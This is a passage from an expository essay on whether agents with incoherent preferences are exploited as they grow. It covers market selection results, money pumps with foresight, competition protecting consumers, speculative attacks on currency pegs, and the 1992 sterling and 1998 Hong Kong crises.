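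Income can hide the loss, because wealth still rises whenever growth outpaces it. Suppose the agent's wealth grows by 0.3 percent between decisions and each decision costs 0.1 percent. After 1,000 decisions, the agent has about 7.4 times its starting wealth. A consistent rival with the same growth and no losses has about 20 times its starting wealth, so the incoherent agent has fallen to 37 percent of the rival's level. The ratio between them falls by 0.1 percent per decision, whatever growth rate they share.

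Whether falling behind matters depends on what the agent wants its wealth for. A pension fund whose wealth grew sevenfold can still pay its pensioners, but a company that has to outbid a richer rival for a factory site will probably lose.

### A coin that comes up heads 60 percent of the time

Economists have long argued that competition removes agents that fall behind in this way. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business that behaves like a well-informed profit maximizer will prosper and expand, while one that doesn't will lose resources until only outside money can keep it going. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley call the general idea the market selection hypothesis and use a simple betting market to show how selection works.

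Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time. Before each flip, two bettors spend the same fraction of their wealth on tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. Both have logarithmic utility, so the best plan for each is to split the money in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails. The accurate bettor believes heads has a 60 percent chance and spends 60 cents of every dollar on heads tickets and 40 cents on tails tickets. The misguided bettor believes the chance is 50 percent and spends 50 cents on each.

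Both pay the same price for a ticket. When heads comes up, the accurate bettor's wealth therefore grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, relative to the other's. When tails comes up, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

**0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201**

so the misguided bettor loses about 2 percent of its relative position per bet.

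This number is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the misguided bettor's beliefs. In general, if outcome s has true probability p(s) and the bettor gives it probability q(s), relative entropy is the sum over all outcomes of p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s)). It is zero when the beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose the misguided bettor starts with a thousand times as much money. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.91, the lead is gone after 6.91/0.0201, or about 343 bets on average. A millionfold lead would last about 686 bets. The next table shows how the lead disappears if exactly 60 percent of flips come up heads.

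| Bets made | Misguided bettor's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 200 | 94.7% |
| 300 | 70.4% |
| 343 | 50% |
| 400 | 24.1% |
| 500 | 4.1% |

The rich bettor's fortune barely changes over the first hundred bets. The accurate bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 7.5 relative to the rich bettor's, but because the accurate bettor started with so little, the amount won is still small. Most of the rich bettor's losses come between bets 200 and 500, when the accurate bettor has enough money to win large amounts. A rich agent that checked only its own balance might notice the problem quite late.

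When the misguided bettor falls behind depends partly on luck. The bettor has about an even chance of being ahead after 343 bets and about a 2 percent chance after 1,000.

### Who survives in the long run

Blume and Easley showed that when everyone follows the same savings rule, agents who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody does that, the best forecasters don't necessarily win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, later proved that when equally patient agents choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and the market drives the others out.

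Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning any division of goods in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. In such an allocation, beliefs and patience alone determine who survives. When each flip or other event is independent of the last, their later survey puts this in a single number for each trader:

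**survival index = ln β − relative entropy**

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to the next period compared with the present one. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, its consumption falls toward zero. The index doesn't include starting wealth, so a larger fortune only delays this decline. It doesn't include attitudes to risk either.

Patience can make up for bad beliefs. In the coin market, β is also the fraction of wealth a bettor keeps for the next round. If the misguided bettor keeps 98 percent and the accurate one keeps 95 percent, their indices are about −0.040 and −0.051, and the misguided bettor ends up with nearly all the wealth. The accurate bettor has made no mistake by its own standards, since it preferred to consume more early on. Survival is therefore an imperfect test of whether an agent chooses well, and this applies to firms too.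 According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner (1999) showed that firms maximizing their expected discounted dividends will almost surely fail at some point, while firms following other rules have some chance of lasting forever.

It is an even less direct test of coherence. The bettor who believes the coin is fair is coherent, because its two probabilities add up to 100 percent. It loses because it is wrong about the coin. All the traders in Blume and Easley's main model are expected utility maximizers, so the model doesn't show how fast an agent with circular preferences would lose ground. The compounding still applies to such an agent, because any steady disadvantage per bet, whatever its cause, will use up a finite lead if the betting continues.

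### Markets in which misguided traders last

The selection result also requires a complete market, meaning one where traders can bet on every possible outcome. In the standard version, traders must also be equally patient, and the total supply of goods must stay within fixed bounds.

Blume and Easley construct an incomplete market in which the trader with the mistaken belief wins. Two investors start with equal wealth and can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One investor knows this, while the other believes that the asset triples it. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, so the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to less than 2 percent in ten periods. The accurate investor would bet against the tripling, but the market offers no such bet. Blume and Easley describe the example as contrived, but it shows that accurate beliefs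 are of limited use to a trader who cannot bet on them.

Growth can weaken the result too. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that market selection works if either the economy's resources or traders' relative risk aversion (how much they dislike gambling a given fraction of their wealth) is bounded. The result doesn't extend much beyond those cases. In an economy that keeps growing, traders' preferences, as well as their beliefs, can affect who survives.

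*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) makes the best-known argument that misguided traders can do well. Noise traders in its model misjudge how much returns vary. Those who underestimate the variation take more risk, and since risky assets pay more on average, they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar attitudes to risk. Noise traders can dominate the market in this model with a probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and consume more.

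Blume and Easley, whose own theory the model challenges, raise two objections. First, the model assumes that noise traders don't affect prices, which is hard to defend once they own most of the market. Their mistakes might then move prices in ways that rational traders can profit from. The second objection is about averages over a large crowd, and it is easier to see with a cruder example than theirs.

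Suppose a million people each start with $1. In every round, each person bets all their money at even odds that their own coin will land heads, which it does 60 percent of the time. After 10 rounds, about 6,000 people have any money left, but they have $1,024 each, so the crowd's total has risen to about $6.2 million. After 40 rounds, there is only about one chance in 750 that anyone has any money left. A few lucky members keep the crowd's total growing for a while, but in a crowd of any fixed size, everyone eventually goes broke.

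The objection is convincing about the long run, but a group of misguided traders making less extreme bets could stay ahead for a long time. A theorem about eventual outcomes is therefore of little use to a rational investor who has to retire in 20 years.

### Lottery winners and football players

Lotteries offer a rare test of whether extra wealth protects people from financial failure, because chance decides how much each winner gets. In *The Ticket to Easy Street?*, Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba (2011) checked bankruptcy records for 34,987 people who won between $600 and $150,000 in a Florida lottery game from 1993 to 2002. Of these, 1,934 (5.5 percent) filed for bankruptcy within five years. The table gives the raw rates for the smallest and largest prizes.

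| Prize | Winners | Filed in first two years | Filed in years three to five | Filed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 14,668 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| $50,000 to $150,000 | 1,212 | 1.0% | 4.3% | 5.3% |

After adjusting for the year of the win and a change in the game's prizes, Hankins and colleagues found that large winners' bankruptcy rate was 1.63 percentage points lower than small winners' in the first two years and 1.21 points higher in the next three. Over the full five years the difference was 0.42 points, which could easily be due to chance. The median large prize was $65,000, enough to cover the unsecured debts, about $52,000, of players who had gone bankrupt shortly before winning.

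The paper's conclusion that the money postponed bankruptcy but didn't prevent it may be somewhat too strong, because only 64 large winners went bankrupt and the five-year estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with large prizes preventing nearly a third of bankruptcies or causing some extra ones. The evidence is clearer on the delay and on what happened to the money. Large winners who went bankrupt had about as much unsecured debt as small winners who did, and their net assets were not significantly higher.

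Professional football players in the United States receive much larger sums. In *Bankruptcy Rates among NFL Players with Short-Lived Income Spikes*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2015) studied players who typically earned several million dollars over a few years. The standard economic model predicts that these players will save heavily during their careers and rarely go bankrupt afterwards. Of the players drafted from 1996 to 2003, about 16 percent filed for bankruptcy within 12 years of retiring. The filings began soon after retirement, and players with higher career earnings were not much less likely to file.

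Neither study measures incoherence. Someone who consistently cares little about the future would also spend a windfall and might go bankrupt. Hankins and colleagues list several possible reasons for the winners' behaviour, only some of which involve inconsistency. One is that winners plan to invest the prize but then overspend, against their own long-run preferences. Another is that many people know little about managing a large sum. Carlson says in Caltech's *More Money, Same Bankruptcy Risk* that the football results don't explain why the players go bankrupt so often.

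The two studies cast doubt on an assumption behind the case for large buffers, that an agent's losses stay the same size as it gets richer. The winners' losses seem to have grown with their wealth. If their spending mistakes had stayed at their old level, a prize larger than most bankrupt players' debts should have kept many winners solvent for longer than a few years.

### Agents that see the pump coming

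Losses add up only if they recur, and an agent that notices it is trading in a circle can stop, as the philosopher Frederic Schick argued in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). Being willing to pay a cent for each swap on its own doesn't commit the agent to paying three cents for all three. Likewise, someone who would accept each bet in a Dutch book separately can still turn down the whole set.

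If Schick is right about an agent, it stops after losing at most a few cents and never makes the thousands of swaps assumed in the earlier arithmetic. But to stop, the agent must remember its earlier swaps and be willing to act on what it remembers. A more careful agent might look ahead before the first swap.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined such agents in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His result depends on what the trader does after the agent refuses an offer. In the fruit example, the agent again has an apple and a dollar, and prefers apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple. This time it knows that the trader plans to offer three trades at a cent each, so it works out its last choice first and reasons backwards from there.

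Suppose the trader leaves for good as soon as the agent refuses an offer. At the third offer, the agent would swap its pear for an apple. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with an apple, while refusing would leave it with a quince, which it prefers. So it would refuse the second offer. The first offer then amounts to trading the apple and a cent for a quince, and the agent accepts. Because it looks ahead, it pays only once and keeps the quince.

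Suppose the trader comes back three times whether or not the agent accepts, always offering the fruit that the agent prefers to the one it holds. The agent will accept the last offer whatever it did before. If it also accepts the first two, it ends with an apple and 97 cents. If it refuses the first and accepts the others, it ends with a pear and 98 cents. It prefers the apple, so it accepts the first offer, and by the same reasoning the second. The agent therefore pays three cents to end with the fruit it started with, even though it foresaw all three offers.

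Foresight does not limit the number of rounds either. At each offer, the agent will end one swap further along if it accepts than if it declines, and it always prefers to be further along. If the trader announced 99 offers, the agent would foresee all of them and still end up with an apple and one cent, like the agent that never looked ahead.

The agent could escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. It would then have to turn down the last swap even though it would prefer to accept it at that point. Backward reasoning also works only if the agent knows which offer is last and expects to keep reasoning the same way until then. Persistent traders who can announce how many offers they will make are probably rare, so Rabinowicz's case is better evidence that foresight can fail than that it usually fails.

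### Losses that shrink as the agent learns

An agent can also limit repeated losses by learning from its results. Suppose a third bettor joins the coin market, starts by treating every possible frequency of heads as equally likely, and updates after each flip by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If heads comes up in exactly 60 percent of flips, this bettor falls behind the accurate one by a factor of about 26 after 1,000 bets and about 800 after a million. The bettor who keeps assuming 50 percent falls behind by a factor of more than 500 million after 1,000 bets.

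The learner's disadvantage keeps growing, but only with the square root of the number of bets. In logarithmic terms, the stubborn bettor loses the same amount on every bet, while the learner loses less and less. Blume and Easley found that even such small differences matter in the very long run. Among Bayesian learners who all initially considered the truth possible, the market selects those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because they learn faster.

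In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) used resistance to exploitation to define good reasoning for an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. They imagine a program that publishes prices every day for mathematical statements, such as the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, while it slowly proves more theorems. Other programs can trade at these prices. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial time) can exploit them.

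The criterion allows prices to be incoherent on any given day, and a trader may profit from them for a while. If a trader gains $1 on the first day, 50 cents on the second, 25 cents on the third and so on, its total never exceeds $2, which the criterion allows. If it instead gained $1, then a half, a third and a quarter of a dollar, and so on, its total would be only about $14.40 after a million days but would eventually exceed any amount. The criterion rules that out if the trader's risk is bounded. Losses therefore have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, which shrinking toward zero doesn't guarantee.

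The paper proves that a program can meet this standard, but the program it describes is far too slow for practical use. The criterion sets no single limit for all traders on how much they can gain before the prices improve, so the loss, though finite, could be very large. The guarantee doesn't cover traders with more computing power than the definition allows or traders willing to risk unlimited losses.

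## Whether greater reach brings more exploitation

The traders in these examples find the agent and trade with it at no cost to themselves. A real exploiter has to find an incoherent agent, work out where its choices conflict and put up money, and will do so only if this is profitable. So the argument from exposure depends on the exploiter's costs as well as the agent's reach.

### What an exploiter needs

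According to Bales, others can exploit an agent's preference in practice only if they know about it, want to take advantage of it and are able to do so. For example, if the agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, a trader needs some of the mineral to exploit them.

Greater reach mostly raises the chance that somebody notices an agent's inconsistency. Suppose each counterparty independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing it. The foundation that makes four grants a year would have only a 0.04 percent chance of discovery each year. At the travel agency that quotes prices to 100,000 customers a day, somebody would almost certainly notice on the first day. Adding customers beyond that point hardly changes the chance of discovery, although more of them may exploit the inconsistency once one has found it.

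An exploiter's motive depends on the possible gain and on how the agent might respond. A trader who cheats a small shop risks losing a customer, while one who money-pumps a government might lose a licence or face a new law. A large agent's trades may also be too big for most would-be exploiters to take the other side. Growth can therefore make an agent's inconsistencies better known and more tempting to exploit, while leaving fewer parties able to do so.

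Consistent preferences also protect an agent from only some kinds of exploitation. Bales observes that people usually take advantage of one another through lies, threats, economic power or better information, none of which requires the victim to have circular preferences. If an agent repairs its preferences, an exploiter can try one of these instead. An agent's total losses to others may therefore rise with its reach even if incoherence causes little of the increase.

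### The size at which an agent is worth exploiting

Suppose finding a flaw in an agent's choices costs 10,000, and using the flaw yields 0.1 percent of the exposed stake, which is everything the agent puts at risk in the decisions the flaw affects. The exploiter breaks even when the exposed stake is 10,000/0.001, or 10 million. The table assumes that the agent exposes everything it owns.

| Exposed stake | What the flaw would yield | Yield minus search cost | Share the agent loses |
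|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | −9,000 | 0% |
| 9 million | 9,000 | −1,000 | 0% |
| 11 million | 11,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that grows from 9 million to 11 million goes from losing nothing to losing 11,000, without becoming any less consistent. A fixed loss has the opposite pattern, since it takes a smaller share from a richer agent. In the growth formula, the number of exposed decisions, n, is zero below the threshold because no counterparty has noticed the flaw.

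With a single flaw, the share lost rises once and then stays at 0.1 percent. It can keep rising if the agent has smaller flaws that become worth finding as it grows. Suppose the agent also has ten flaws that yield 0.01 percent each and a hundred that yield 0.001 percent each, all equally expensive to find. The ten become worth finding at 100 million and the hundred at 1 billion, so the share lost rises to 0.2 percent and then 0.3 percent. With only one flaw of each size, it would rise only to 0.11 percent and then 0.111 percent. The case for growing exposure therefore depends on large agents having many small flaws as well as a few big ones.

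A small agent may not be safe if it resembles other small agents. A thousand shoppers who each expose 10,000 have a combined stake of 10 million. If the same trick works on all of them, as it might on many copies of one AI system, a seller can afford to study them as a group. Searching for a trick can also be cheap, since customers have exploited AI shopkeepers just by chatting with them. If a search costs 10 instead of 10,000, the stake needed to justify it falls to 10,000.

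More exploiters don't necessarily mean larger losses. If ten traders each spend 10,000 to find the same flaw in the agent with 100 million, and they share the proceeds equally, they break even while the agent still loses 100,000. If the traders instead compete for the agent's business by offering it better terms, the agent loses less.

### How competition can protect an incoherent agent

*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes someone who wrongly believes that an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs nothing in an ordinary market, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. It becomes expensive if the person believes that only apples from one farm will work and the farmer knows about this belief.

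In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) turned this idea into a theorem. They showed that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if a monopolist could have exploited her. They call such a series a Dutch book, though it works like a money pump.

Laibson's lecture slides work through a case. A consumer has 6 units of food to cover three days, with 3 for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. If she eats c₁, c₂ and c₃ on the three days, her scale of value on day one is

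**ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)**

and on day two it is

**ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃**

On day one, she gives days two and three equal weight, so she wants to eat the same amount on each. She doesn't foresee that by day two she will give that day twice the weight of day three and want to eat twice as much on day two as on day three.

A monopolist can exploit the change in her preferences twice. On day one, he offers to even out her food over the later days and keeps a little for himself. On day two, he offers to move some food back from day three and again keeps some. She accepts each offer because, by her preferences that day, it is at least as good as what she has. The table shows her food for each day.

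| | One monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the day-one trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the day-two trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist ends up with about 0.33 units, or 5.6 percent of her food, and she has less to eat each day. A second trader could offer her slightly more than the first and still make a profit. A third could beat that offer, and the bidding would continue until she got one unit for each unit she gave up. At that price she would still make both trades, but she would end up where she started without losing any food.

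The result holds more generally for the same reason. When traders compete, what the consumer receives has the same market value as what she gives up. If later prices match those implied by earlier prices, she can't end up with less food on every day through equal-value trades, because that basket would be worth less than her original one. In the growth formula, e is therefore zero for this kind of exploitation, and a hundredfold increase in the number of trades would still cost her nothing.

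The theorem allows consumers to hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but it requires their preferences to be time-separable, meaning that the value of each day's consumption doesn't depend on what they consume on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* proposes a different condition on preferences that also rules out the money pump in a market. It also cites Gabrieli and Ghosal's (2013) finding that a competitive equilibrium can fail to exist when preferences over time are not transitive. That is a serious gap for an agent like the one with the fruit, whose preferences are circular at every moment, unlike the consumer in Laibson's example, whose ranking is consistent each day but changes over time.

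### Trading costs and wrong predictions about oneself

Real trades have transaction costs even when nobody profits from them. In an earlier version of the same paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that these costs make money pumps plausible again, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

Suppose each trade in the food example uses up 0.05 units in handling, and the traders take only enough to cover that. The consumer still finds the day-one trade worthwhile, so she gives up 0.05 units to get 2.975, 1.4875 and 1.4875. On day two she gives up another 0.05 to move food back to that day, and ends up with 2.975, 1.95 and 0.975. She has less than she started with on every day, although no trader made a profit. Her loss is closer to self-cancelling effort than to exploitation, since her second trade undoes the first.

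A consumer who correctly predicted her own behaviour would have refused the first trade. She would know that she would divide the remaining food two to one on day two, so paying for an even split would be pointless. According to Laibson's slides, even a monopolist can't pump her. Foresight helps her more than it helped the fruit agent against Rabinowicz's persistent trader, because her preferences on any one day don't go in a circle.

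An agent with great reach can lose more to small fees than to clever opponents. A firm that reverses its decisions a million times a year pays a million transaction costs, even in perfectly competitive markets. It can avoid these costs by accurately predicting which decisions it will reverse, even if its preferences are inconsistent over time.

### Losses that competition leaves in place

An agent can avoid a money pump and still end up worse off. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5 units of food for the first day, 2 for the second and 1.5 for the third. Competitive trading again takes her to 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, so nobody has pumped her, but she is worse off by her own standards on each day. On day one she would have preferred her original food to this outcome, on day two she has the same amount to eat but less for the next day, and on day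 three she has less to eat. This happens even if she foresees everything, because on day one she can't stop herself from trading on day two.

*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* evaluates such markets more favourably. It shows that competitive markets give people with inconsistent preferences the greatest opportunity to get what they want, by letting their earlier and later selves trade voluntarily. The two results are compatible because this one concerns the opportunities people have, while the other concerns how they rank what they end up with.

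Competition may also fail to remove hidden charges. Laibson describes a model he built with Xavier Gabaix in which some bank customers don't notice the fees for extra services when they open an account. Suppose an account costs the bank $100 a year to run, half the customers are naive and pay $90 in fees, and the other half avoid the fees with $20 worth of effort. Competition pushes the upfront price down to $55, where the bank breaks even. Naive customers then pay $145 in total, while the account costs careful customers $75, including their effort.

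A rival could offer an honest account for $100 and warn everyone about the fees. But a customer who understood the warning would do better to stay at the first bank and avoid its fees, which would cost only $75. The rival would have paid to educate people who had no reason to join it. The model doesn't contradict the theorem, because its naive customers have overlooked a price and need not have inconsistent preferences. But it shows that a costly mistake can persist even when many sellers compete.

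Auctions are a closer match to incoherence. Laibson reports that Hossain and Morgan (2003) ran 80 auctions on eBay with different shipping charges. Revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14 with a $3.99 shipping charge, including the charge. Bidders should care only about the total, but they paid more when the seller split it into two parts. Competition among the bidders pushed the price up instead of protecting them.

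When buyers' judgments are noisy, how much competition lowers markups depends on how the errors are distributed. Laibson reports calculations from a 2016 paper he wrote with Gabaix and others. If buyers' errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, increasing the number of sellers from ten to a million reduces the markup to 0.001 percent of its original size. If the errors follow a bell curve, the markup falls only to 32 percent, because with so many sellers, each buyer is likely to overrate at least one by a lot.

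Competition doesn't always protect large agents. A household can buy groceries from thousands of shops, but a navy that wants a nuclear submarine may have only one or two suppliers. An agent that grows by making more ordinary purchases stays in competitive markets, but one that grows by buying things few others could buy may end up dealing with monopolists who have studied it carefully.

### When exploiters run short of capital

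Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) explains why traders may be unable to exploit a mistake they have correctly identified. Professional traders mostly use other people's money. If a mistake gets worse before it gets better, the traders lose money, and their clients may take the losses as a sign of incompetence.

Suppose a fund invests $100 million of its clients' money in an asset that is worth $1 but sells for 80 cents because a large investor is selling irrationally. The fund buys 125 million units. The large investor keeps selling until the price reaches 60 cents, and the fund's holding falls to $75 million. Worried clients withdraw $30 million, so the fund has to sell 50 million units at 60 cents, when the asset is most underpriced. When the price reaches $1, the remaining 75 million units bring in $75 million. The fund has made $5 million for its clients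 instead of the $25 million it would have made without the withdrawals.

A trader who expects this will bet less. The risk is greatest when the incoherent agent is large, because its trades can push prices further from their true value and it can outlast its opponents. A large agent can therefore offer the largest potential profit and still be hard to exploit.

Traders' limited capital protects an incoherent agent mainly from bets that take a long time to pay off. It doesn't protect the agent from every money pump. A trader who charges the agent a cent for each swap of fruit makes a certain profit every time and needs almost no capital.

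### A fixed exchange rate that cannot last

Currency crises bring these considerations together. A state fixes its exchange rate by promising to exchange its currency for foreign currency at a set price, and its central bank holds reserves of foreign currency to keep that promise. If the central bank also creates money and lends it to the government to cover growing deficits, the state is following two policies that can't continue together. As Flood and Kramer (1996) explain, the central bank must sell reserves to hold the exchange rate, and eventually the state has to give up one of the policies. In practice, it more often gives up the fixed exchange rate.

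Paul Krugman showed in 1979 that speculators will attack such a currency before the reserves run out on their own. In 1984 Robert Flood and Peter Garber used a simpler version of his model to calculate the date of the attack.

Let D be domestic credit, R the reserves and M the amount of money people hold, so that M = D + R. Let S be the price of one unit of foreign currency, which the state fixes at 1. People want to hold less money when they expect it to lose value, so their demand is

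**M = b(S − k · g)**

where g is the expected monthly rise in S, b is a constant, and k measures how strongly people react to that rise. Because g is a monthly rate, k comes out in months.

While people expect the peg to hold, S is 1 and g is 0, so they want to hold exactly b in money. If the central bank creates m of new credit each month, people exchange the extra money for foreign currency, and reserves fall by m a month. If m is 5, reserves of 100 would last 20 months.

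To see why speculators don't wait that long, suppose they buy all the remaining reserves and the state lets the currency float. The money supply is then just D, which keeps growing by m a month. The exchange rate at which people are willing to hold this money is

**S = (D + k · m)/b**

Economists call this rate the shadow exchange rate, the rate that would apply if the reserves were gone. It rises by m/b a month, and substituting m/b for g in the demand equation gives M = D, as it should.

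A speculator who buys foreign currency from the central bank at 1 profits if the shadow rate is above 1 and loses money if it is below. The next table assumes that domestic credit starts at 100, so b is 200, and that k is 4 months.

| Month | Domestic credit | Reserves left | Shadow rate | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 160 | 40 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 16 | 180 | 20 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 18 | 190 | 10 | 1.05 | 5% |
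| 20 | 200 | 0 | 1.10 | nothing left to buy |

If everyone planned to attack in month 18, anyone who moved slightly earlier could take the reserves and the 5 percent gain. Somebody else would then move earlier still, until the attack came in month 16 and there was no gain left to compete for. At that point D + k · m equals b, and since b also equals D + R, the remaining reserves must be k · m, or 20. Reserves have been falling by m a month since the start, so the attack comes at

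**T = R/m − k**

which is 100/5 − 4, or 16 months. The speculators take the last 20 units all at once.

Doubling the reserves to 200 delays the attack to month 36, which more than doubles the life of the peg because k stays the same. But if the state also doubles its credit growth to 10 a month, the attack again comes in month 16.

The speculators in this model know exactly what will happen, and competition leaves them with no profit. They pay 1 for foreign currency that is worth 1. The state loses its peg even though no one buys its reserves for less than they are worth. As in Laibson and Yariv's markets, competition among well-informed exploiters can eliminate the gain from exploitation. Speculators can make money only if some of the model's assumptions fail. For example, they may be unsure of the state's plans and attack later than the model predicts.

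In the table, people's money holdings drop from 200 to 180 during the attack, but in practice this assumption regularly fails. *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (Flood, Garber and Kramer, 1995) points out that central banks usually prevent the drop by creating new money to replace what they have taken in, which economists call sterilization. In the example, sterilization would keep the money supply at 200 after the attack and make the shadow rate 1.10 from the beginning, so the peg would collapse immediately. Real pegs with such central banks last longer. Flood and colleagues therefore developed a different model, prompted by the collapse of the Mexican peso in December 1994. The simple formula helps explain why an attack comes early, but it does not predict the date well.

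### Sterling in September 1992

Britain's crisis had a different cause. Britain belonged to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which in effect tied the pound to the German mark. German interest rates were high, so Britain needed high rates too to keep investors holding pounds. But Britain was in a recession, which called for lower rates. On 16 September 1992, known as Black Wednesday, the government announced an increase in interest rates from 10 to 12 percent and then another to 15 percent, but investors kept selling pounds. Britain left the ERM that evening.

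According to The Herald, the Bank of England sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September 1992. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* reports that worldwide currency trading had by then reached $880 billion a day, 39 times what Britain spent on Black Wednesday. In 1952 the Bank had still been able to overpower the market. A state's ability to hold off speculators thus depends on how large its reserves are relative to the money they can bring against it, and by 1992 Britain's reserves were too small.

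Britain sold much more than it lost. The Independent reported that Norman Lamont, then chancellor, later objected that intervention only swaps one currency for another. He was right about the sale itself. If a central bank sells $100 for pounds at $2 each, it gets £50. It loses money only if the pound then falls. At $1.60, the £50 is worth $80, so the bank has lost $20.

The official estimates follow this logic. The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put the loss at £3.3 billion, measured at February 1994. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* gives the same figure as $4.9 billion and explains that the Treasury compared the reserves' later value with their value had it not intervened. Another Treasury minute released at the same time, *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives $4.19 billion for 3 August 1992 to 1 April 1993. Newspapers reported higher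 figures, such as the £4 billion in The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*.

A loss of £3.3 billion comes to about £57 for each person in Britain. The country could easily afford this, which fits the view that the strong can absorb their errors. But the government's reputation for economic competence was harder to replace, and estimates based on reserves don't include it.

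Britain didn't pay for the whole defence itself either. The Independent reported in October 1992 that official reserves had fallen by only $7.69 billion, to $42.67 billion, because the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had financed much of the intervention. The published figure made Britain's position look better than it was. The Herald says Lamont was privately "increasingly anxious" about how the government was concealing the true state of the reserves. A very powerful state can shift even more of the cost to other countries. In the 1960s, other countries pegged their currencies to the dollar and their central banks bought the dollars that nobody else wanted, so the United States could expand credit for years before the system broke down.

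A few days after Black Wednesday, France faced almost the same attack as Britain and spent a similar amount. The Economic History Society's *A small remark with big consequences* notes that France kept its peg and the Banque de France recovered its reserves. It also argues that Britain could have stayed in the Exchange Rate Mechanism. If so, Britain's policies were not strictly incompatible. Its government found staying in too expensive, and speculators profited by correctly guessing that it would give up.

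### Hong Kong in August 1998

Under Hong Kong's currency board, the authorities held US dollars to back all the base money they issued, so they couldn't expand credit without limit. The peg to the US dollar therefore didn't have the kind of built-in contradiction found in Flood and Garber's model, but speculators still attacked it during the Asian financial crisis.

When people exchanged Hong Kong dollars for US dollars, the supply of local money shrank and interest rates rose automatically, which tended to push share prices down. Speculators therefore sold the currency and also bet on a fall in the stock market. They could profit from the second bet even if the Hong Kong dollar's peg to the US dollar held.

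In the second half of August, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority bought shares worth about HK$118 billion, or US$15 billion. It had foreign reserves of more than US$90 billion, and as a large holder it could raise the price of the shares the speculators had sold. The peg survived, and the government later made a profit on its shares. The speculators were also unlucky, because Russia defaulted on its debt that month and many hedge funds lost heavily. Some of the attackers may have been short of capital when they needed it, as Shleifer and Vishny's theory would predict.

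Greater reach both exposed Hong Kong to attack and helped it respond. Its policy in one market affected another, where speculators could place a second bet, but the authorities could also act in that second market. A state with the same peg and no reserves to spare would have been exposed in the same way but unable to defend itself like this. Speculators can also attack a consistent policy, as they did here, so an attack by itself isn't evidence of incoherence.

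### How closely incompatible policies resemble incoherent preferences

The resemblance is strongest in the prices. In month 18 of the example, a state that was still defending its peg would be selling foreign currency at 1 while its credit policy made that currency worth 1.05. An agent whose prices for bets on rain and on dry weather add up to more than a dollar makes a similar mistake. In both cases, an outsider can profit from a conflict between two of the agent's commitments. The state's conflict may also arise as it did at the furniture maker, with a finance ministry and a central bank each pursuing a reasonable goal.

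A government can follow incompatible policies and still have consistent preferences. It might prefer to have 16 months of easy credit and a stable currency and then a collapse, rather than cut its spending now. If an election is due in month 15, this could be a shrewd plan for the government, even if it is bad for the country. We can't tell from the loss of reserves alone how the government ranked these outcomes.

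Speculators also can't keep profiting from a peg's collapse the way someone can keep running a money pump. Once the state floats its currency, they have no fixed price to attack unless the state pegs the currency again. Britain never pegged the pound again. After 1992 the Bank of England stopped intervening to defend the pound and began to target inflation instead.

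## Whether higher stakes magnify each error

Britain lost about £3.3 billion defending the pound in 1992. If the Bank of England had sold twice as much foreign currency at the same prices, Britain would have lost about twice as much from the same mistake. The argument from stakes starts from this point, but it also includes the stronger claims that some errors can destroy an agent however rich it is and that more valuable options can make an agent behave worse.

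### The same mistake with more money behind it

The growth formula implies that an agent that keeps making the same mistake equally often loses a larger share of its wealth only if its stakes grow faster than its wealth. This can happen when it borrows. An investor with $1 million who makes a mistake costing 2 percent of the stake loses at most $20,000 without borrowing. If the investor borrows $4 million and makes the same mistake with all $5 million, the loss is $100,000, or 10 percent of the investor's own money. So a large agent is worse off than a small one in this respect if lenders let it borrow more per dollar it owns.

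### Acquisitions by small and large companies

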